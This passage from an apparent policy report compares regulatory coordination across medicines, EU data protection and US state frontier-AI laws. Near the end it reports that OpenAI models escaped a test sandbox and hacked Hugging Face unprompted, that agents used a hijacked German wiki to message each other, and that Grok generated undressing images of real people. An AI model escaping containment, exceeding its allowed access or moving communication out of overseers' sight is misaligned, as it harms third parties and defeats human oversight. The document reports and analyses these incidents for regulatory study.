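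Other countries' right to object also limits what a company can gain from choosing a lenient reference state. A lenient bank supervisor could help a bank for years, but a lenient reference state's assessment has to get past every country where the company wants to sell. This check is weaker if those countries lack the staff to read the assessment closely.

### Reviewing together or relying on another agency

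Agencies can also save time by reviewing the same medicine simultaneously. For cancer therapies approved between 2010 and 2019, the median review took 200 days at the FDA and 426 days in Europe, and companies had applied to the FDA a median of only 20 days earlier (Lythgoe et al., *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials*, 2022). The review itself therefore caused most of Europe's delay.

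In 2019, the FDA started Project Orbis, in which companies submit a cancer drug to several national agencies at about the same time. The agencies discuss their reviews, but each makes its own decision. Australia and Canada joined first, and Britain, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and Israel followed. The EMA is not a full partner.

Orbis has not put the partners on one timetable. Pink Sheet's *Taking A Look Back, And Forward, With US FDA's Project Orbis* reported that several countries did not keep up with the US. In Kim and colleagues' sample of early cancer approvals, companies typically applied in Australia more than 600 days after applying to the FDA. Even after approval, patients may not get a drug. Laliman-Khara, Moradian and Horowicz-Mehler point out in *PROJECT ORBIS AND GLOBAL ONCOLOGY ASSESSMENT* that countries apply different tests when deciding whether a drug is worth paying for.

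Under reliance, an agency goes further and uses another agency's assessment in place of most of its own work. Since January 2024, Britain's regulator has offered a faster route to approval for medicines that the FDA, the EMA or one of several other agencies has approved, though it can still refuse them.

Relying on another regulator's decisions frees staff for other work, but the country also takes on that regulator's mistakes. A country that followed the EMA in 2014 would have approved ataluren, and one that followed the FDA would not have. A country that accepts approval from either agency, and rarely checks, ends up with the more lenient decision on each drug, so it would have had both ataluren and Relyvrio.

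### Lawsuits after approval

In the United States, a drug company also answers to state courts. A patient injured by a medicine can sue under state law, and a jury may find the warning on the label inadequate even though the FDA approved its wording.

The Supreme Court allowed such a suit in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method, and a Vermont jury awarded her about $7 million. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it could not obey both the FDA and the state. The Court disagreed, 6–3, because FDA rules let a company strengthen a warning without prior permission, and Wyeth had not shown that the agency would have blocked the change. The two demands differed in degree, and Wyeth could have satisfied both by meeting the stricter one.

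In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled the other way on medical devices, holding that federal law blocked most suits over devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process. Charles Riegel had sued after a balloon catheter burst during his heart procedure. The Court relied on a clause in which Congress barred states from setting device requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. Congress had written no such clause for prescription drugs. Patients can still sue over the many devices that go through a lighter review, and over breaches of FDA rules.

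The two demands can be incompatible for makers of generic drugs, because they must copy the original drug's label. In 2011, the Supreme Court blocked suits over generic drugs' warnings in *PLIVA v. Mensing*.

Economists Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman asked in a 2009 working paper whether lawsuits add safety once the FDA has reviewed a product. Suppose a vaccine costs 10 to make and expected lawsuits add 4 to its price. If the threat of lawsuits makes the company prevent harm worth 5, the extra cost is worthwhile. If the FDA already requires the same precautions, lawsuits prevent no further harm, and someone willing to pay 12 goes without the vaccine because it sells for 14. Part of the 4 compensates injured patients, but some goes to legal costs. This resembles the problem of stacked penalties, except that the FDA contributes a review before sale rather than a fine.

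Philipson, Sun and Goldman tested their argument on a federal programme that took effect in 1988. Families who believe a vaccine injured a child must claim from a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, before they can sue the manufacturer. The programme sharply reduced lawsuits. The researchers found that vaccine prices fell, with no sign that vaccines became less safe. Vaccines are a favourable case for their argument, because governments monitor them closely and the fund still compensates families. The result may not hold for products that are monitored less closely after approval.

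Lawsuits add more when the FDA could not have seen the danger. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 20,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about an 86% chance of missing the harm. The majority in *Wyeth* noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits can uncover hidden hazards.

The argument for limiting lawsuits therefore depends on a demanding review before sale. Frontier AI developers in the United States get no such review, because the state frontier laws mainly require documents and, in Illinois, an audit. Exempting developers from lawsuits in return for meeting these requirements would remove an incentive without replacing it.

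### What AI regulators do not yet share

Regulators of medicines agreed on standards for evidence before they relied on each other's work. ICH's guideline on running trials came in 1996 and its common application format in 2000. The FDA and the EMA expanded their cooperation from 2003, Project Orbis began in 2019, and Britain's present recognition route opened in 2024. Mutual recognition within Europe is older, but EU law had already set common testing requirements for its members. This order does not prove that common standards made the cooperation possible, but an agency would find it hard to rely on a trial if it could not judge how the trial was run.

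AI evaluation has no equivalent standard. The three American state laws let each developer choose its own tests and danger thresholds. One developer could spend an afternoon asking its model questions, another could hire specialists to spend months trying to get past its model's safeguards, and both could report that their models cannot help someone build a weapon. A common standard would have to specify how hard testers must try, what access they need, which version of the model they test and what they record.

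Regulators do have a small start, because the definitions that the three state laws share do some of the work of ICH's medical dictionary.

The rest could be harder for AI than it was for medicines. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can update a model or connect it to new tools within weeks. Trial patients also resemble later patients fairly well, but people who want to misuse a model will look for weaknesses that the testers missed. Medicine regulators had decades of experience with trials before 1990 and still needed ten years to agree on an application format. Until AI regulators agree on something similar, a regulator that accepts another's evaluation has to trust the other's choice of tests as well as its reading of the results.

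## What does data protection show?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one national authority can handle a company on behalf of the whole EU, but a company with no office in the EU answers to every national authority separately. OpenAI has been in both positions, so its history allows a comparison between having a lead authority and having almost no coordination. The United States has a third arrangement, in which each state writes and enforces its own privacy law.

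### How the one-stop shop works

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 in what are now the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). When a company's use of personal data affects people in several of these countries, the authority where the company has its main establishment takes the lead. That is usually the place of its central administration in Europe, or the place where it makes its decisions about data. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. A disputed case goes through five steps:

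1. The lead authority investigates. People can complain to their own national authority, which passes the complaint on.
2. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
3. If an objection is relevant and reasoned, the lead authority either amends its draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which every national authority has a seat.
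4. The Board settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it cannot reach that in time.
5. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

Other authorities can still act alone in a few situations, such as when a case affects only their own residents or needs urgent measures.

Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads more of the important cases than any other authority. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 2,189 cross-border complaints since 2018. The DPC was the lead authority for 1,927 of them, and two thirds of those came through an authority in another country.

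### How the Board changed Irish fines

In December 2018, the DPC began to investigate whether WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta), told people clearly enough how it used their data. These included people who had never used WhatsApp but whose phone numbers were in a user's contacts. The DPC's draft decision of December 2020 proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. The DPC could not reach agreement with them and referred the dispute to the Board in June 2021.

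In July the Board ruled that the DPC must consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group and every infringement, not only the most serious, when setting the fine. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. In its final decision in August 2021, the DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least 4.5 times what it had proposed.

Fines rose in other disputes too. The figures below come from the Board's binding decisions and the DPC's final ones.

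| Case | Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear information (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, use of data for advertising (2022) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

Each row compares two judgements of the same facts, as the paired bank ratings do. But the Board sees only cases where another authority objects, and authorities have rarely objected that Ireland was too strict. So the table shows that Ireland set lower fines than its peers wanted in these cases, but not how often it did so.

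### Was Ireland too lenient?

Ireland has a motive for leniency, since technology companies bring it jobs and tax revenue. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) reports that noyb, an Austrian privacy group, accuses the DPC of effectively not enforcing the GDPR against large American technology companies. Noyb also criticised the appointment in 2025 of commissioner Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook Ireland and WhatsApp. In January 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Ireland's challenge to a Board instruction to widen its investigation of Meta's use of sensitive data. The complaint in that case was filed the day the GDPR took effect.

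The DPC has answered some of these charges. In the Meta transfers case, it proposed ordering Meta to suspend the transfers and argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate. Its fines since 2018 total €4.04 billion. The DPC also lacks the motive that bank supervisors have, because the Irish government funds it and any fines it collects go to the national treasury.

Those fines are weaker evidence of toughness than they look, because part of the total came from the Board's rulings. But the two sides seem to have moved closer. According to *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* (McMahon, 2026), the Board made no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it interprets as growing consensus. The DPC's €530 million fine on TikTok in April 2025, over data transfers to China, went through without a dispute. Ireland may have come to share its peers' view of suitable fines, or it may have learned what they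 would reject. Either would mean that the right to object has worked, even when nobody uses it.

The right to object works less well for investigations. The Board can raise a fine, but it has no investigators of its own and depends on the evidence the lead authority collects. Carletti and colleagues' model of banking predicted that a local supervisor will investigate less thoroughly when it expects a stricter central authority to act on what it finds. Ireland's refusal to widen the Meta investigation fits that prediction, although the DPC's stated reason was that the Board had no power to direct its inquiries.

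### Few fines, long cases and little money collected

National authorities enforce the same regulation very differently. The table combines McMahon's figures for 2025 with PPC Land's for Portugal.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €531 million | €133 million |
| Germany | 499 | About €48 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | About €45 million | €139,000 |
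| Portugal | 2 | €47,000 | €23,500 |

Ireland's average depends on one case, against TikTok. The DPC's other three fines were on Irish public bodies and totalled €773,000. France imposed about €487 million in fines, nearly all of it on Google (€325 million) and the fashion retailer Shein (€150 million). Those two cases were mainly about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. Cookies are covered by a separate EU law that does not assign cases to a lead authority, so France could act against companies whose GDPR cases Ireland leads.

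Large cross-border cases take years. The WhatsApp case took two years and eight months, and the TikTok case took about three and a half years. The DPC received 315 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025 and concluded 208, so its backlog grew. Most of the concluded complaints (163) ended in an agreement between the person and the company.

Collecting the fines takes even longer. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that companies had paid only about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. Under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the largest companies usually appeal. So the unpaid total is partly a result of court procedure rather than DPC leniency. But the delay weakens the incentive to comply whatever its cause. If a company can earn 8% a year on its money and owes no interest on the fine,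 paying €225 million five years late is equivalent to paying about €153 million on time.

The EU has responded with deadlines for cross-border GDPR investigations. It adopted a new procedural regulation on 26 November 2025 (Pingen, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, 2026). According to the Council of the EU, an investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The regulation also reduces differences between national procedures, which are partly responsible for the delays (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, 2026).

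The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, but Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains that it covers only cases opened after 2 April 2027, so all current investigations continue under the old procedures. The WhatsApp investigation took 24 months to reach a draft, which would exceed the normal limit but fit within the extended one. The deadlines will not shorten court challenges to fines, which can take years.

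### OpenAI without a lead authority

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no office in the EU. Authorities in all 30 countries could therefore act for their own residents. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

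On 11 April, the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI made a set of changes. Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT briefly disrupted programmers' work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also increased, which may explain part of the recovery.

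Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened their own investigations. In April 2023, the Board set up a task force so they could exchange information. The task force could not decide cases, and its May 2024 report contained only preliminary views. By March 2026, only Italy had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

Having many regulators thus produced one ban and one fine, fewer penalties than a company might fear. Gailmard's model may explain this. Once Italy had forced changes that OpenAI could offer to all its European users, each of the other authorities had less to gain from finishing its own case. OpenAI's arrival in Ireland is at least as good an explanation, because the other authorities could then send their files there.

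Stacked penalties were still a real risk. If authorities in all 30 countries had each matched Italy's €15 million fine, the total would have been €450 million. If each had scaled that amount to its population, the total would have been closer to €115 million.

### The Italian fine and the move to Ireland

The order of events decided the Italian case. OpenAI created an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug and later transferred its European data processing to Ireland. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* describes the transfer as a way to come under the DPC, as Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok had done.

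| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI creates its Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante bans the processing of Italian users' data |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally charges OpenAI with breaking the GDPR |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises the subsidiary, and Ireland becomes the lead |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | A court in Rome annuls the fine |

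The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis for using personal data, had not informed people properly, had not reported the bug to the Garante and had no adequate age check. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The court in Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) ruled for OpenAI on one of them, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide, and did not need the others.

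The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the Board about companies that open a European office during an investigation. Under that opinion, the new lead authority takes over pending cases, and jurisdiction can change until a final decision is made. Italy's case was still open when Ireland became the lead authority.

The Garante had sent Ireland the files on continuing breaches and kept those on breaches it considered finished before February 2024. The judge rejected this division because the opinion refers "mainly", not exclusively, to continuing breaches. She added that a court would otherwise have to examine the details of each breach before deciding which authority had the power to act. She did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

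Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the DPC to deal with them, since the file "merely changes hands". *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any recognised base there. If it cannot, no authority can act on the launch.

Other authorities had already passed their OpenAI files to Dublin, which suggests they thought Ireland could take on the cases. In February 2026, however, The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) listed X, TikTok, Google and Meta, but not OpenAI, as the companies under large-scale investigation.

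The answer matters for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no office in the EU. Garante Privacy (2026) reports that Italy restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' data in early 2025, and that about a dozen authorities are investigating the company. Suppose each of 12 authorities has a 20% chance of fining DeepSeek €15 million. The expected total is €36 million. If DeepSeek opened an office in one EU country before any of them decided, and the new lead authority could not act on past conduct, the expected total for that conduct would fall to zero. DeepSeek could choose its regulator and the timing of the switch by deciding where and when to open the office. Even if the new lead authority could take over the cases, a company might prefer dealing with one slow authority to dealing with twelve.

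### What changed once Ireland led

OpenAI now discusses new products with one authority, the DPC, before launch. In February 2025, it told the DPC about its plans for ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as comparing flight prices or booking a restaurant. The DPC reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment, watched a technical demonstration and asked for clearer information for users. OpenAI rewrote its notices to include a warning to keep watch over the agent, and launched the product in the EU that July.

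The DPC has dealt with other companies' AI training in the same way. In June 2024, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted nearly a year, during which the DPC asked the Board for a Europe-wide opinion on AI models. Meta resumed after improving its notices, its objection form and its filters for personal data. LinkedIn reduced the amount of data it planned to use and strengthened its measures to keep under-18s' data out of training.

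This approach disrupted users less than Italy's ban, because the changes came before the products launched. It also let one authority delay a plan in all 30 countries, which Italy could not do. But these talks settle no legal questions. The DPC stresses that it has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's training, and there is no fine or court ruling from which other developers could learn what the GDPR requires of them. Developers also know that a lead authority that prefers talks to formal cases is less likely to punish them for an earlier launch.

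In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that its engagements on AI had risen significantly between 2021 and 2025. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes recent talks with several global technology companies about AI agents and the training of models. The DPC now does much of this work for the whole of Europe with 295 staff, who also handle complaints about Irish hospitals and schools.

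### Fifty breach laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law and no lead authority. In 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. Alabama and South Dakota were the last of the 50 states to do so, in 2018. The law that applies depends on where the affected people live, so a company with customers nationwide may have to check every state's law after a single breach.

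State breach notification laws mostly differ in degree. Florida and Colorado require notice within 30 days, Texas allows 60, and some states require only that companies avoid unreasonable delay. But a few requirements conflict. California requires the letter to affected residents to describe the breach in general terms, while Massachusetts forbids it from describing the nature of the breach. Companies solve this by sending Massachusetts residents a different letter, which is easy because they know where their customers live.

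Because the states passed their laws at different times, researchers could measure the laws' effects. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared changes in identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet adopted one. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

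The effect is modest. Romanosky and colleagues cite an estimate that breaches caused up to 35% of identity thefts whose cause was known, so the laws would have cut total identity theft by about 2% at most. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The data also cover only reported thefts, and letters about breaches may prompt more people to report thefts, which would make the laws look less effective than they were. The laws would also look less effective if companies improved their security nationwide because of one state's law, since states without a law would have benefited too.

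### The growing set of state privacy laws

Breach laws apply after data has been exposed. Broader privacy laws, the first of which California passed in 2018, let people see the data a company holds on them, have it deleted and stop the company from selling it. By the end of 2025, 19 states had passed such laws, or 20 counting Florida's narrower one. Most follow a similar template and leave enforcement to the attorney general, but California also has a specialised privacy agency.

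The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that privacy laws in all 50 states would cost out-of-state companies a total of $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The estimate assumes that every state passes a law. The cost would be lower if companies could reuse most of their compliance work, and some reuse is likely because the existing laws are similar.

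### Do companies follow the strictest law everywhere?

ChoicePoint, an American data broker, at first did only what one state's breach law required. In February 2005, it disclosed that criminals had obtained personal data from it and notified about 35,000 people in California, then the only state whose law required notice. After protests from other states' attorneys general, it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere, extending notification nationwide more because of public pressure than convenience.

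Companies also made opposite choices about the GDPR. Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide in 2018, and later extended those in California's privacy law to customers across the United States. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish company to contracts with its American one, which took them out of the GDPR's reach.

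Larger studies also have mixed results. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Sites, including those the GDPR did not cover, sharply reduced their connections to outside technology firms, many of which collect visitors' data. But Frankenreiter (2022), in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, studied the privacy policies of American online services and found that many gave European users protections they did not give Americans.

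These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A website needs a separate version to keep a tracking tool for some visitors and remove it for others, whereas a privacy policy can grant rights to Europeans in one extra paragraph. Companies seem to extend a strict rule to everyone when dividing their users would be expensive, and to keep it local when extending it would reduce what they earn from everyone else.

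A frontier developer can vary notices, opt-outs and age checks by country, and OpenAI could have limited its 2023 changes to Italy. But every version uses the same model, so governments that want their rules to benefit people elsewhere can expect more from regulating how developers build a model than from regulating how they present it to users.

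## What has happened where several authorities have dealt with the same AI developer?

By December 2026, frontier AI developers had faced several authorities at once in at least three cases. California's safety law spread to two other states, governments around the world reacted to sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok, and regulators investigated a cyberattack by OpenAI's models.

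### One law in three states

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was stricter than the law it has now. It would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year and to be able to shut their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the dangers "hypothetical", OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, which left out the audits and the shutdown rule. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

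New York's RAISE Act originally differed considerably from California's SB 53 in its definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if the legislature amended it, and the amendments removed most of those differences. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. Illinois then copied the template and added a yearly audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had failed to get audits into either of the earlier laws.

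OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, including the audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes a state-by-state campaign the company began after its push for a federal law stalled in Congress. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the plan "reverse federalism", meaning that states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) named three elements every state should adopt: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He also said states should not add much else and should leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to the federal government.

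OpenAI may support matching laws because they save it money and may improve safety, and it accepted an audit it could have fought. But Gizmodo described the campaign as an effort to make state rules as favourable to the company as possible, and a company that helps write the template also influences what the template leaves out.

The EU's code of practice may also have influenced the state laws. It came out in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, and its signatories also agree to have a safety framework and report incidents. That summer, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt this proposal, and the three states' definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the EU's list of systemic risks. The code probably lowered the cost of complying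 with the state laws for companies that had already signed it, but that does not show that legislators copied it.

Copying partly substitutes for coordination. It keeps the three states from making incompatible demands and lets a developer reuse most of its documents, but it does not decide which state should investigate an incident or how much one company should pay in total. Copying also gives the first state's negotiations great influence over later laws. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how industry pushback softened SB 53, and a company that wins a concession in California may not have to win it again in the next state. A later state can still add to what it copies, as Illinois did, at least when the largest company affected doesn't object.

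Governors, legislators, companies and advocacy groups all took part in these negotiations, mostly within one state at a time, but the sponsors do talk to each other. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in September 2026, Wiener, New York's Alex Bores and Illinois's Daniel Didech jointly asked AI companies to agree on a safety pact. Because the request was addressed to the companies, it would not by itself lead the three states' offices to share reports or divide up cases.

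The prediction of weak incentives fits this case best of the three. The incentives are weak because the laws mostly require documents and cap the fines at amounts that a large developer would barely notice, not because of the dilution in Dixit's model. If each state had relied on the others to punish developers, later states should have set lower fines, but New York and Illinois set higher fines than California for repeat violations. How the states will enforce the laws together is unknown, since two of the three have not yet taken effect.

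### The response to Grok's images

In early January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were asking xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok was posting the results. The pictures showed real women and some children. The table combines the list in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) with later actions that The Herald (2026) and the law firm Macfarlanes reported.

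| Date in 2026 | Authority | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Paris prosecutors | Said they would investigate |
| 3 January | India's IT ministry | Told X to report how it was stopping obscene content, and was not satisfied with the first answer |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Demanded an explanation by 9 January, then opened a formal investigation on 12 January |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of the year, then opened a formal investigation on 26 January |
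| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | Restricted Grok until X had effective safeguards, and announced legal action two days later |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Promised to act after Newsom called for an investigation |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner | Widened an existing investigation of X to include xAI |
| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO | Announced an investigation of X and xAI |

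X changed Grok twice in that time. On 9 January, it limited image generation to paying subscribers, who could still undress people in pictures, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* pointed out. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. X also stopped users from generating new pictures of this kind, but only where they were illegal.

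Most authorities don't seem to have waited for another regulator to do the work. Eight of those in the table acted within two weeks. In Gailmard's model, regulators free-ride because finding evidence takes effort, but here it took almost none because Grok's pictures were public. Some authorities did leave the matter to others. Ireland's media regulator worked through the European Commission, and no American federal regulator had responded officially by 16 January.

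The demands did not conflict either, since every authority wanted the images to stop. X could have satisfied all of them by removing the feature everywhere. Instead, it made one change for everyone and another only where the law required it, much as many online services gave the GDPR's protections only to Europeans.

The early demands look too weak, because X's first response left the feature available to anyone who paid. X made the larger change after two countries had cut off access and Ofcom had opened a formal case. This timing suggests that losing a market worried X more than letters did, but X was under other pressure at the same time. On 9 January, three American senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their terms of service, and X may have feared removal from their app stores more than it feared any regulator.

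Excessive penalties are still possible. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* notes that the Commission could fine X 6% of its annual revenue, and Ofcom could impose its own fine or seek a ban. Data protection authorities could then punish the use of the same people's pictures under a different law. Britain's two regulators did co-ordinate their investigations, according to Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*. Authorities used laws on online content, communications, privacy and crime rather than laws on frontier AI, so each law has its own scale of fines. Nothing from those first weeks shows whether the authorities will take each other's fines into account.

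### Who had to be told about OpenAI's cyberattack?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated test environment and, without instructions to do so, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems itself, told law enforcement, and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. On 31 July, a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before disclosing publicly that their models had broken into other organisations' systems (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic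 After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*).

| Law | Position in July 2026 | Did OpenAI have to report the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to the state |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Not yet in force | Arguably not, even if they had been |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August | Lawyers disagree, and OpenAI did report it |

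At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories, and three of the categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires all of the following:

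- The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The models may have met the first condition by getting past OpenAI's restrictions, but they may only have been using every means available to finish their task. The second is also arguable, because OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive. Arnold and Llerena consider the third the hardest to meet, because an intrusion that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They object that a developer must settle all these questions before it has to report anything, even though reports are meant to help answer them.

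The states' copying had a drawback here. If each law had a 40% chance of covering a new kind of incident, three laws with independently written definitions would have a 78% chance that at least one covered it. Three laws with the same definition would still have a 40% chance, however many offices could receive the report. The copied definition saves developers work, but it does not make the public more likely to learn about an incident that California's drafters did not foresee.

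The state laws can still change. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack. If only California widens its definition, the three laws will no longer match, and OpenAI will have to choose between the uniformity it campaigned for and the stronger law it now wants.

### Gaps in the European reporting duty

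OpenAI did file a report under the EU's law, but mainly because it chose to read its duty broadly. Article 55 covers models that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI said it had never released the model primarily responsible. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Act probably did not require a report, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product goes on sale. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, takes the opposite view of this attack but expects that similar ones could fall outside the duty.

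Two other OpenAI incidents exposed further gaps. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

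The wiki incident caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any reporting deadline applied. The EU code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and the incident fits neither category well. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered it, and a duty to report is of little use when the company has not noticed the incident.

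The press accounts disagree about what OpenAI reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that a report on the wiki had arrived but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI reported neither the wiki incident nor the RubyGems one. Either way, the Commission can enforce only a general requirement to report "without undue delay". Freshfields explains that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models like OpenAI's. The Commission has published a reporting template for general-purpose models, but it does not define which incidents companies must report.

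### Many investigations of the same attack

Once the attack was public, several authorities wanted to know more about it:

- Early in August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General said the members believed that OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products put their states at risk.
- On 24 August, Alabama, a member of the coalition, announced its own subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).
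- On the same day, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- In October, the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.
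- Also in October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News (2026), in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

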